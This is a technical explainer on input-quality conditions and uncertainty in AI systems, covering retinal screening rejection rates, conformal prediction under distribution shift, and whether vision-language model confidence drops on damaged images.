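Google has since licensed the model to partners in India and Thailand, who aim to provide 6 million screenings over ten years, according to Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*. Poor photographs remain common. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked a random sample of 4,537 patients after more than 600,000 screenings, and only 3,941 had gradable photographs. They found that the system detected 97% of severe cases, but that figure can't include the other 13% of patients, who had no agreed grade to compare with the system's output.

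Other products set very different thresholds for declining an input. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* describes a programme that ran two systems, IDx-DR and RetCAD, on the same 1,716 patients. IDx-DR could not analyse the photographs of 438 patients (25.5%) and gave no result. RetCAD recommended excluding at least one eye in 120 patients (7%), but still gave a score for each. Giving both a warning and a score lets the clinic decide what to do, although a busy clinic may use the score and ignore the warning.

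A system can also reject too few inputs. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports that the AI in an Indian public clinic accepted 682 of 686 eyes, or over 99%. Human graders judged 50 of the eyes ungradable, but the AI recognised only four of those (8%). Its high answer rate could therefore be mistaken for good performance.

Refusing to grade a photograph doesn't ensure that a doctor examines the patient. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) describes a trial at 24 hospitals in Tanzania that followed people whose screening showed disease that required a specialist. Within eight weeks, 35.9% of those who had AI-supported screening attended a specialist clinic, compared with 18.2% under standard screening. The faster AI-supported pathway helped, but almost two-thirds of the people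 in it still did not attend in time. If people with rejected photographs behave similarly, many will get no diagnosis from either the AI or a doctor.

### From a refusal to a condition report

When the Thai system rejected a photograph, the nurse learned that the photograph was unsuitable, but not that the room was too dark. To learn which conditions lead to more rejections, someone has to record the conditions and compare how often the system answers in each. If a clinic found that the system accepted 92% of photographs taken in a room with blinds and 65% of those taken in a bright corridor, it would know to put the camera in the room with blinds.

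Such a comparison can show that the model declines more often under a certain condition, but that condition may not be the cause. In the Indian public clinic, 21 of the 50 eyes that human graders found ungradable had cataracts, which cloud the lens. A clinic with many older patients might therefore have a low answer rate even in perfect light. The drop in the answer rate also differs from the loss of accuracy. In the invented fog that lowers confidence, the answer rate falls by 60 points and the accuracy on all scenes falls by 35.

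Some conditions are impossible to identify at the time of use. The group in the X-ray example is patients who have fluid around the lung but no tube, and nobody knows who has the fluid until a doctor diagnoses it. A hospital could calculate the group's answer rate only after the diagnosis.

The answer rate won't show a problem when the model's confidence doesn't respond to the condition, as in the fog that leaves the answer rate at 80%. To detect this failure, someone has to check answers from that condition against the truth. A few checks are enough when the failure is large. Suppose an engineer checks ten of the model's answers in fog and raises the alarm if two or more are wrong. The engineer would raise a false alarm less than 2% of the time if the error rate were the expected 2%, and would detect the failure about 94% of the time at the actual error rate of 37.5%. All ten answers must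 come from fog, because ten drawn from all weather might include only one or two foggy scenes.

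## What can conformal prediction guarantee in a particular condition?

Checking ten answers in fog can reveal that a model is failing there, but a driver also needs to know how much to trust the next answer. Conformal prediction partly solves this by having the system output a set of possible answers, such as "pedestrian or cyclist" for a dim figure at the roadside, instead of giving one answer or declining. The user chooses how often the set should contain the correct answer, and labelled examples determine how large the set must be. The share of sets that contain the correct answer is called coverage.

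Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered conformal prediction in the 1990s. It works with any model, however poor, and needs no access to the model's internals. But the basic guarantee holds only on average over all inputs, so it can be met even if most of the prediction sets made in fog are wrong. Later methods extend the guarantee to new mixes of conditions, to chosen conditions and to conditions that drift.

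### From scores to a set of answers

The textbook by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, begins with the simplest version, split conformal prediction. It needs a trained model and a separate collection of n labelled examples, called the calibration set. "Calibration" here means choosing a threshold, rather than making confidence match accuracy. The procedure has three steps:

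1. Give each calibration example a score for how badly its correct answer fits the model's output. For a classifier, a common score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label.
2. Choose the share of misses to allow, α. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
3. For a new input, calculate the score of every possible answer and keep those with a score of q or less.

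Suppose an engineer has 1,000 labelled road scenes and wants 90% coverage, so α = 0.1 and k = ⌈1,001 × 0.9⌉ = 901. If the 901st smallest score is 0.80, the set for a new scene contains every label that the model gives a probability of at least 20%. If the model rates a figure as 70% pedestrian, 25% cyclist and 5% signpost, the set is "pedestrian or cyclist".

The guarantee comes from ranking the score for the new scene's correct answer among the 1,000 calibration scores. That answer isn't known yet, but if the new scene is no different in kind from the calibration scenes, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,001. The set contains the correct answer exactly when that rank is 901 or lower, which has a probability of 901/1,001, or just over 90%. In general, coverage is at least 1 − α and, if no scores are tied, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

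This argument holds even for a bad model, because a bad model gets larger sets. It requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 1,001 scenes is equally likely. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable. Calibrating in summer and driving in winter violates exchangeability, because a winter scene is more likely than a summer one to have a high score.

The formula also sets a minimum number of examples. With eight examples and a 90% target, k = ⌈8.1⌉ = 9, but there is no ninth score, so the method treats the threshold as infinite and includes every label in the set. A finite threshold requires at least nine examples for a 90% target and 19 for a 95% target.

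For a model that predicts a number, such as the distance to an obstacle, the score can be the size of the error. If q is 1.5 metres, the system reports its estimate plus or minus 1.5 metres. It reports the same margin in sunshine and in fog, although its errors may be much larger in fog.

### An average can hide a failure in fog

Suppose 900 of the 1,000 calibration scenes are clear and 100 are foggy, and the car meets the same mix on the road. The sets might contain the correct answer in 95% of clear scenes and 45% of foggy ones. Average coverage is then 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, so the guarantee holds even though most of the sets in fog omit the correct answer. Coverage of 100% in clear weather and zero in fog would also satisfy the guarantee.

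Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give a medical example. A doctor tells each patient the range their blood pressure should be in after treatment, and the ranges are right for 95% of patients overall. The ranges could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right for enough older patients to keep the overall rate at 95%.

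The guarantee on average coverage also fails when the mix of conditions changes. If half of the scenes are foggy, coverage falls to (95% + 45%) / 2 = 70%, and if all of them are, it falls to 45%. This is a covariate shift, because only the mix of scenes has changed.

### Reweighting the examples for a new mix

The remedy that Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* is to count some calibration examples more heavily than others. Each example gets a weight equal to the likelihood ratio:

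w(x) = probability of input x in use / probability of input x in the calibration set

If the calibration set has 900 clear scenes and 100 foggy ones but the road has an even mix, each clear scene gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 = 5/9, and each foggy scene gets 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. Each group then has a total weight of 500, which matches the even mix.

To find the threshold, the software sorts the scores as before and adds up the weights until they reach 90% of the total. The total includes the weight of the new scene, whose score the software treats as infinite because the correct answer is unknown. For a new foggy scene, the total is 1,005, so the threshold is the score at which the running sum reaches 904.5.

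Reweighting makes the result depend more on fewer examples. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is:

effective n = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

In this example, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (900 × (5/9)² + 100 × 5²) = 360, so the threshold is about as uncertain as one calculated from 360 unweighted examples, although the engineer labelled 1,000.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with a target of 90% coverage. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, ordinary conformal prediction averaged 90.2% coverage without a shift. When they resampled the test data to favour certain inputs, coverage fell to 82.2%, and the correct weights brought it back to 90.8%. Weighted coverage varied more between splits than ordinary coverage had without a shift. They found the same spread without weights when they cut the sample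 to the effective size of the weighted one, so the smaller effective sample explains the extra variation.

In practice nobody knows the exact weights, but engineers can estimate them without labelling new scenes. They train a second classifier to tell calibration inputs from new inputs. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, that input's weight is proportional to p / (1 − p). In the wing test, estimated weights gave 91.0% coverage, but that test had only five input variables, while a camera image has millions of pixel values.

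Reweighting restores the average on the new mix, but it doesn't guarantee 90% in fog. In the road example, the higher threshold might raise coverage to 99% in clear weather and 81% in fog:

| How the engineer sets the threshold | Coverage in clear weather | Coverage in fog | Average on an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, unweighted | 95% | 45% | 70% |
| One threshold, reweighted | 99% | 81% | 90% |
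| A separate threshold for each condition | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The improvement in fog is still large, and part of it is certain. If half the cases are in fog and half in clear weather, an average coverage of 90% requires at least 80% in fog, because clear-weather coverage can't exceed 100%.

### A separate threshold for each condition

The last row of the table is Mondrian conformal prediction, another method from Vovk and colleagues. The engineer divides the calibration set into groups and runs the procedure separately within each one. For fog, the threshold is the 91st smallest score among the 100 foggy scenes, and the engineer applies it to each new foggy scene. The rank argument then applies among foggy scenes alone, so coverage in fog is at least 90%.

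A guarantee for each condition also holds if the conditions become more or less common. If coverage is 90% in both clear weather and fog, it averages 90% whether fog makes up a tenth of the scenes or all of them, as long as the fog is the same kind as before. Separate thresholds are therefore more useful than reweighting when the engineer can list the conditions and collect examples of each.

Setting a separate threshold for each condition leaves less data for each threshold. The guaranteed 90% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn, so the true coverage with any particular set can be higher or lower. It usually lies between about 88% and 92% with 1,000 examples, but between about 84% and 95% with only the 100 foggy ones. An engineer who also wants separate thresholds for fog at night and fog on wet roads will soon have too few examples in each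 group.

Mondrian groups can't overlap. A foggy night scene can't belong to both a fog group and a night group, so the engineer has to create a third group for foggy nights.

### Why no method can cover every single input

Ideally, the guarantee would hold for each individual scene, not just for each group. Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that when inputs vary continuously, any method that guarantees coverage at every input, whatever the data distribution, must output intervals of infinite expected length at almost all of them. The calibration set almost never contains the exact input in question, so unless someone assumes that similar inputs have similar errors, the model could fail at that input and the data would look the same.

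Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee is possible. Suppose a doctor wants 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients, without naming the groups. An obvious way is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses, 0.5% of patients, fell in a group containing a tenth of patients, they would be only 5% of that group. But the intervals would have to be very wide. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better, because it must achieve 95% coverage in every such group, including arbitrary collections of patients with nothing in common.

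In the road example, guaranteeing 90% coverage in any tenth of the scenes, without naming that tenth in advance, would require about 99% coverage overall. Naming fog as a group in advance is much less demanding, because it requires larger sets in fog but allows smaller ones in clear weather.

*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) describes a method between guaranteeing coverage only on average and guaranteeing it for every possible input. The user chooses the groups for which the guarantee should hold, and the groups can overlap. The threshold becomes a sum, for example a base value plus one adjustment for fog and another for night, so a foggy night gets both adjustments.

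The software finds these values by quantile regression. For 90% coverage, it penalises a score above the threshold nine times as heavily as a score the same distance below it. With a single threshold, the total penalty is smallest at the 90th percentile of the scores, which is essentially the split conformal threshold. With several adjustments, minimising the same penalty leaves about 10% of the scores in each group above their threshold. The software includes the new scene in the fit and tries each possible answer for it, which makes the guarantee exact for a finite number of examples.

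For a collection of groups G₁ to G_d, coverage within each group G lies between these limits, where the upper one requires scores that vary continuously:

1 − α ≤ coverage in G ≤ 1 − α + d / ((n + 1) × P(G))

With 1,000 examples, three groups (all scenes, fog and night) and fog in a tenth of scenes, coverage in fog lies between 90% and 93%. With 20 groups, the upper limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer rules out needlessly large prediction sets.

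Gibbs and colleagues treat a group as an extreme covariate shift, in which every new input comes from that group. Their method can therefore also guarantee coverage under a chosen family of shifts, such as any change in the proportion of fog. When the family is too complex for an exact guarantee, the method estimates the coverage it will achieve under a particular shift. In their simulations, these estimates closely matched the measured coverage. An output such as "the target is 90%, but the estimated coverage for this kind of input is 84%" is close to a condition report, although it measures the reliability of the prediction sets rather than the model's accuracy.

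### Set size as a condition report

Once each condition has its own threshold, the average size of the prediction sets indicates how difficult each condition is for the model. If the sets contain an average of 1.2 labels in clear weather and 3.5 in fog, at 90% coverage in both, the model needs about three times as many guesses in fog to be equally reliable. A user can understand that comparison without knowing about scores or thresholds.

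Separate thresholds can reveal that fog lowers a model's accuracy, even when it doesn't lower the model's confidence. With a threshold set in clear weather, the sets for foggy scenes would stay small and often omit the correct answer. If the threshold for fog is set on labelled foggy scenes, it rises because many of the correct answers have high scores, and the sets grow.

An engineer with those labels could measure accuracy in fog directly, which would be a simpler condition report. Conformal prediction adds a set of possible labels for each new scene, which can be large for an obscure figure and small for an obvious lorry. Engineers can track the average set size without labelling more scenes. If the average in clear weather grows from 1.2 labels to 2, something has changed, and the cause may be a condition that nobody has listed.

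The audit by Sharma and Dutta (2026), *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, shows how set size behaves in vision-language models. These models chose among 1,000 kinds of object, and the thresholds came from ordinary photographs with a target of 90%:

| Model | Labels per set, photographs | Labels per set, sketches | Coverage on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
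| CLIP | 11.5 | 26.7 | 86.1% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.5 | 14.1 | 86.0% |
| SigLIP | 5.0 | 9.3 | 86.4% |

The sets roughly doubled in size on sketches, which correctly indicated that sketches are harder, but they were still too small to reach 90% coverage. Set sizes are also hard to compare between models. CLIP's sets were about 2.3 times as large as OpenCLIP's even on photographs that each model classified correctly, because CLIP spreads its probability over more labels.

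Set size also has a ceiling. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a set can easily contain all four, which *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) calls "valid but uninformative". Two conditions that both produce full sets look equally bad, even if the model is right 40% of the time in one and 25% in the other. A full set can also result from a lack of data rather than a weak model, if the engineer had fewer than nine examples of the condition. A report based on set size should therefore include the number of examples used to set each threshold.

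### An unseen condition, wrong weights and changed answers

None of these methods can guarantee coverage in a condition that is missing from the calibration set. If no calibration scene contains a sandstorm, there is no sandstorm group to calibrate on. Weighting the calibration scenes doesn't help either, because the likelihood ratio for a sandstorm has a zero in the denominator, so the weight isn't finite.

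In principle, weighting can warn of an unfamiliar input by producing a set that contains every label. In the road example, where the calibration weights add up to 1,000, a new scene with a weight above about 111 makes up more than a tenth of the total. The running sum then never reaches 90%, so the set contains every label. But engineers often limit large weights to keep the sets useful. When Tibshirani and colleagues estimated weights with random forests, which combine many decision trees, about 2% of inputs got a probability of exactly 1 and hence an infinite weight, so they capped the probability at 0.99. Such a cap is reasonable for a familiar input with a badly estimated weight, but it can also remove the warning about an unfamiliar one.

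In an unseen condition, coverage can be much lower for some kinds of object than for others. On Sharma and Dutta's sketches, average coverage was about 86%, but between 10% and 12% of the object classes had coverage below 70%, and the worst class had zero coverage. Giving each class its own threshold, based on photographs, raised CLIP's average coverage slightly but left the worst class at zero. The thresholds classes needed for photographs were almost unrelated to those they needed for sketches.

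Coverage was poor mostly in classes where the model was inaccurate on sketches. For CLIP, coverage on sketches had a rank correlation of 0.70 with accuracy on sketches, but only 0.14 with accuracy on photographs. Engineers with only photographs would therefore have had little idea which classes were at risk. A correction that used unlabelled sketches brought CLIP's average coverage back to 89.8%, again without helping the worst class. Labelled sketches raised the worst class's coverage to 75%, but even 15 labels per class, or 15,000 in all, brought it only to about 53%. Larger models were more accurate, but about as many classes had coverage below 70%.

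Wrong weights cause a more predictable loss of coverage. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) shows that coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the expected mix of inputs and the real one. With only two conditions, clear weather and fog, this distance is the error in the expected share of fog. If the engineer expects 40% fog and the car meets 50%, coverage can fall by at most 10 percentage points. The actual loss is much smaller, because it is a tenth of the gap between coverage in clear weather and coverage in fog. If coverage is 98% in clear weather and 78% in fog, average coverage falls from the expected 90% to 88%. Even with 100% in clear weather and 75% in fog, it falls only to 87.5%.

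Some guarantees for a single calibration set can weaken when a rare condition becomes more common, because they depend on the largest weight. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), one small group has a weight of about 21 and all other inputs have a weight of about 0.99. These guarantees are then only as strong as they would be for a calibration set 21 times smaller. An engineer relying on one would need far more labelled data because of a group that makes up less than 0.1% of it.

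Reweighting can't correct for a change in the relation between inputs and answers, because the weights depend only on the inputs. If doctors revise the criteria for a disease, for example, the old scores no longer apply. Separate thresholds also rely on the old scores, so they fail too. They also fail if the fog on the road is thicker than in the calibration scenes.

### Adjusting to feedback as conditions drift

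When conditions keep changing in ways that nobody can model, the system can learn from its recent misses. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed α with a value that changes after every prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the latest set missed the correct answer and 0 if it contained it, and γ is the step size. With a 90% target and the researchers' step size of 0.005, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger, and each success raises αₜ by 0.0005. Nine successes balance one miss, so the miss rate settles at one in ten. If αₜ falls below zero, the set contains every possible answer.

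This method needs no assumption about how the data change. After T predictions, the share of misses differs from α by at most:

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (T × γ)

With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the limit is 181 / T, or 18 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 1.8 after 10,000, so the guarantee is of little use for a patch of fog that lasts 100 scenes. Like the original guarantee, it applies only to an average, here over a long period, and unusually good coverage in clear weather can offset misses in fog.

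A larger step makes the system react faster, but it also makes the sets swing between too small and too large. With the small step, if 55% of sets in fog are wrong, αₜ initially falls by only about 0.002 per scene on average, so it would take more than 20 foggy scenes to fall from 0.10 to 0.05.

Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on forecasts of how much share prices would fluctuate, comparing its coverage over two-year windows with that of a fixed α. For Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, the fixed version failed to cover the swings of the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version's coverage stayed close to 90%.

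The method suits share prices because the correct answer arrives the next day. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian usually gets no such correction, and a clinic may wait weeks for a diagnosis. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) studies how the best step size and the remaining error depend on this delay. If the answers arrive 100 scenes late, the system makes no adjustment for fog during the first 100 foggy scenes and keeps adjusting for fog after the weather clears.

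When feedback is available, αₜ can work as a degradation monitor. If it stays far below 0.1, recent inputs are harder than the calibration examples. But αₜ drops only after the misses occur, and it doesn't identify the condition that caused them.

*Green SARC* (2026), which concerns limits on the cost and carbon emissions of AI agents, applied the method to conversation length. It set thresholds on short conversations with a target of 90% coverage, but coverage rose to 98.8% in long ones. The limits were too cautious, so the system rejected work needlessly. Adaptive conformal inference brought coverage back to 90.0%. Cost is convenient here because the system can record it after each step without needing a person to supply the correct answer.

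### Language models under shift

Reweighting is harder for text than for weather, because text has no short list of conditions and almost every prompt is new. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) converts each question into 384 numbers that represent its meaning. It then trains a classifier to distinguish questions in the calibration subject from those in the new subject, and uses the classifier's output to set the weights. This requires a batch of questions from the new subject, but not their answers.

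They tested 16 open models, most of them now old, on multiple-choice questions in 17 subjects, using one subject for calibration and another for testing. This gave 272 pairs of subjects, and the target coverage was 90% for each. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model had coverage well below 90% on some pairs, and several models fell short on more than half. Reweighting raised median coverage for every model and helped most where coverage had been lowest, while making the prediction sets only modestly larger.

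Lin and colleagues also replaced the weight of the new question with the largest weight in the calibration set, because an unfamiliar subject could otherwise produce sets with all six options. This makes the sets more useful, but the 90% guarantee becomes approximate. How far coverage may fall below 90% depends on how much the scores differ between subjects, which nobody can measure without answers from the new subject. Lin and colleagues also warn users not to read the larger sets as evidence that the model has become reliable.

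The average also hides differences within a subject. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) points out that coverage can be above the target on easy prompts and below it on hard ones, and adapts the approach of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès to reduce the problem.

For a language model, the condition that changes may be a software setting rather than the questions. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small models with 12 combinations of two settings, quantization and temperature. Quantization stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Temperature controls how sharply the model's probability concentrates on its most likely answer.

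Changing the temperature can remove the correct answer from the prediction set. Suppose a model gives three options 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1, and the correct answer is the one with 30%. Its score is 0.70. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and the correct answer's score rises to 0.80. If the threshold set at a temperature of 1 is 0.75, the correct answer drops out of the set, although the model, the question and the order of the options are the same.

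Doula and Mühlhäuser ran the models at a temperature of 0.5 with the most aggressive quantization, and used each of the 12 combinations in turn to set the threshold. The target was 90%, and the figures are averages over the eight models:

| Test | Same settings for calibration and use | Different settings, average | Different settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
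| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting text by topic) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On the exam questions, a developer who checked coverage before changing the settings would have expected one set in ten to miss the correct answer, but could have found that one in two did. How much coverage fell depended on both the test and the model. On DBpedia-14, average coverage with different settings ranged from 79.5% for one model to 94.6% for another, so one model's result is a poor guide to another's.

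Swapping the model can have a similar effect. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested a conformal filter that removes doubtful claims from a model's answers. When the filter was calibrated on claims from GPT-4 but used on a smaller open model's output, the share of factual output could fall below the target.

A developer who knows the current settings can solve the problem by calibrating separately for each combination. Doula and Mühlhäuser also considered a service whose settings are hidden from the software that builds the sets. Pooling examples from all 12 combinations gave only 68.6% coverage on the exam questions, because the pooled threshold again ensures coverage only on average. Using the largest of the 12 thresholds restored the target coverage in nearly every case but made the sets larger. Another version computes the set's size under each of the 12 thresholds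 and infers from the pattern of sizes which settings are plausible. It can therefore respond to an unreported change in conditions, but only among the 12 combinations for which it has calibration data.

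## Does a model's confidence fall when its input gets worse?

If a model declines inputs when it is uncertain, this protects users from errors caused by fog only if fog lowers the model's confidence. To test whether confidence falls, researchers damage images or text by known amounts and record both accuracy and confidence. When they damaged photographs, stated confidence fell far less than accuracy. The results for text are more mixed, and in long searches some models express more doubt as their accuracy falls. Many studies record only accuracy, so they can show that a condition harms performance but not whether the model's confidence also fell.

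### Older models and damaged photographs

*Know What You do not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on photographs with random noise, poor focus or JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. The models had to answer a question about each photograph and state their confidence from 0 to 100%. Newer models have long since replaced all three, so the results are a starting point rather than a guide to current systems.

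The easier test had 36 questions, such as what colour a plane was. Average stated confidence was above accuracy for every model, at every severity of every kind of damage. As severity rose, accuracy fell slightly and confidence stayed fairly stable, so the gap widened, clearly for noise but only very slightly for blur and compression. On 29 trickier questions about scenes in Japan, the gap widened clearly for all three kinds of damage. Both tests are small, and one extra mistake on the easier test lowers accuracy by almost 3 points.

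In one case, GPT-4 Vision correctly answered that a sheep had a tag on its ear, with 95% confidence. After the researchers added some noise to the image, it answered that there was nothing unusual on the sheep, again with 95% confidence. In another, Claude's confidence fell as a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto became more blurred, but never went below 60%, even when its answer changed to Lake Como in Italy.

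The models sometimes refused to answer when the damage was severe. Borszukovszki and colleagues counted a refusal as neither right nor wrong, which can make a model look more accurate. For example, a model that would get 18 of 36 questions right has an accuracy of 50%, but if it refuses 12 of the questions it would get wrong, its accuracy rises to 75%. GPT-4 Vision refused most often on blurred photographs and also had the lowest calibration error on them. But with noise on the easier questions, all three models refused about equally often and their calibration still differed.

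To refuse a damaged photograph, a model has to treat the damage as a flaw rather than part of the picture. The models did this more often with blur than with noise, and they sometimes described noisy photographs as pointillist paintings, which are made of small dots of colour.

### Stated confidence and token probability

Borszukovszki and colleagues could not compare stated confidence with token probability, because the companies did not provide the probabilities. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) makes this comparison for two small open models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM. Each model had to identify the food in 100 photographs by choosing from four options. Ferdous then repeated the test with the photographs damaged in six ways, each at three severities. Including the undamaged photographs, there were 19 conditions and 3,800 predictions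 across both models.

Qwen2-VL was 99% accurate on undamaged photographs and at least 87% accurate in every damaged condition except the darkest. When Ferdous cut brightness to 15% of the original and added noise, accuracy fell to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Average stated confidence fell by only 2.9 percentage points, to 87%, and average token probability fell by 5.7 points. A user relying on either signal would have expected a small loss of accuracy, but the actual loss was 77 points.

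The table shows how well each signal separated Qwen2-VL's right answers from its wrong ones, using the error-detection AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Condition | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 99% | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strongest glare | 87% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Strongest motion blur | 93% | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Lowest resolution | 92% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
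| Moderate low light | 92% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe low light | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Outside severe low light, the AUROC for token probability was between 0.82 and 0.99 wherever there were errors. The AUROC for stated confidence was usually close to chance. It reached 1 in a few conditions, but those had only one or two wrong answers.

Small numbers of errors also weaken some of the evidence for token probability. Ferdous singles out four conditions in which the 95% intervals for the two signals do not overlap. Accuracy was 99% in all four, or about one wrong answer in 100, so the AUROC depends entirely on where that one answer ranks. Another mistake might have ranked very differently. The evidence is better for moderate low light, the strongest motion blur and the lowest resolution, because each had seven or eight wrong answers and the intervals still do not overlap.

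In severe low light, where errors were common, token probability lost its advantage. The interval for its score runs from 0.48 to 0.75, which includes the score expected from guessing. Stated confidence scored slightly higher, but the two intervals overlap too much to show which signal was better.

SmolVLM gave a usable confidence number in only one of 15 trial attempts across three prompts, so Ferdous measured only its token probability. The AUROC of that probability ranged from 0.54 to 0.96 and was indistinguishable from guessing in several conditions. In severe low light, SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 97% to 42%, and its average token probability fell from 0.935 to 0.838.

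That fall is less than a fifth of the true loss, but it was the largest in any condition. The five conditions with the lowest average token probability were all at the highest severity. Across all 19 conditions, the rank correlation between SmolVLM's average token probability and its accuracy is about 0.7. Averaging the probabilities would therefore have ranked the conditions fairly well but given badly wrong estimates of how much accuracy fell. It would not have helped a user decide which answers to trust in the dark condition, where the AUROC was only 0.54.

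### Why calibration error hid the difference

Qwen2-VL's stated confidence stayed close to 90% whatever the photograph, much as it was constant in the fog example. On undamaged photographs, its accuracy was 99% and its calibration error was 0.090. At the lowest resolution, accuracy fell to 92%, but calibration error improved to 0.036 because the constant confidence happened to be closer to the new accuracy.

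Calibration error was low for both stated confidence and token probability in most conditions. It rose sharply only in severe low light, to 0.650 for stated confidence and 0.606 for token probability. An engineer who checked calibration only on milder damage would have had little reason to prefer one signal to the other, or to expect this rise.

Ferdous then tried temperature scaling, a standard correction that makes all of a model's confidences more or less extreme by the same rule. For a single probability, the rule is:

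new odds = (old odds)^(1/T)

Engineers choose the temperature T that best fits a set of labelled examples. A value above 1 lowers high confidences, and a value below 1 raises them. Qwen2-VL was underconfident on undamaged photographs, and the best fit was T = 0.5, which squares the odds. A confidence of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes about 99% (81 to 1). This matches the accuracy on undamaged photographs almost exactly, and the calibration error fell from 0.090 to 0.002.

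In severe low light, the same rule raises a confidence of 87% to about 98%, although accuracy is only 22%. The calibration error rose from 0.650 to 0.756. It also rose in four milder conditions, including the strongest glare, where it went from 0.055 to 0.116. Ferdous attributes the failure to the signal being nearly constant, since rescaling it can't add information. The rule made calibration worse because it raised confidence, which was right for the undamaged photographs, but confidence on the dark ones needed to be much lower.

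### How far the result extends

All of Ferdous's photographs show food, and the wrong options were random dishes, which made many questions easy. A computer produced the damage, so a photograph taken in a dark restaurant might have different effects. With about 100 photographs per condition, many of the intervals are wide. The format also required an answer, so the models could not refuse.

The prompt may explain part of why stated confidence stayed constant. Ferdous used one template for each model, and Qwen2-VL's template included a sample reply with a confidence of 85. The model's averages of 87% to 90% are close to that number. Ferdous acknowledges that testing other prompts is necessary before drawing a general conclusion about stated confidence.

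Token probability isn't always informative either. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) tested a compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer and larger relative of Qwen2-VL-2B, on everyday questions about undamaged photographs. Its token probability was about 0.999 on essentially every answer, but only 55.6% of the answers were correct, so no confidence threshold could have separated the correct answers from the incorrect ones. This may be because token probability mixes confidence in the answer with how predictable its wording is, an explanation Erol raises for yes-or-no questions. Erol also blurred 100 photographs that the models had previously handled correctly, and accuracy fell by 3 points, but that test did not measure confidence.

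*Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) cites evidence that larger language models tend to be better calibrated, mostly because their accuracy rises towards their stated confidence. Models of every size in that research were still overconfident. The improvement in calibration could disappear when a damaged image lowers accuracy.

Ferdous recommends handling severe low light by checking image quality before the image reaches the model. A program can do this with little computation by measuring average brightness. But the check, like a written operating limit, covers only problems that somebody has already found.

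### What is known about current models

Current models are much better at vision than those in the damage experiments, but they still make basic visual mistakes on clean images. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs with no steam. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers. The most common were misjudging position or direction and miscounting objects.

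Some of these mistakes point to conditions that a model could report. Of the failures that Kelly and colleagues classified, 16% involved an object that was partly hidden or overlapped another. Extra reasoning also helped far less with vision than with symbols. With more reasoning, the share of question groups that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered correctly every time rose from 55% to 98% in mathematics, but only from 67% to 70% in vision. Models fail more often on these questions than they would on an unfiltered set, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in a trial group had got wrong.

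Two other recent studies, which also measured only accuracy, found that models share many visual weaknesses. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models failed 461 of 2,876 questions on all three attempts. GPT-6 Astra, added later, came first or joint first in 14 of 21 visual abilities but was behind another model on colour. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 models and attributed 53% to visual perception. When five or more models failed the same task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. A general warning about models would therefore cover many of the visual weaknesses of any one model.

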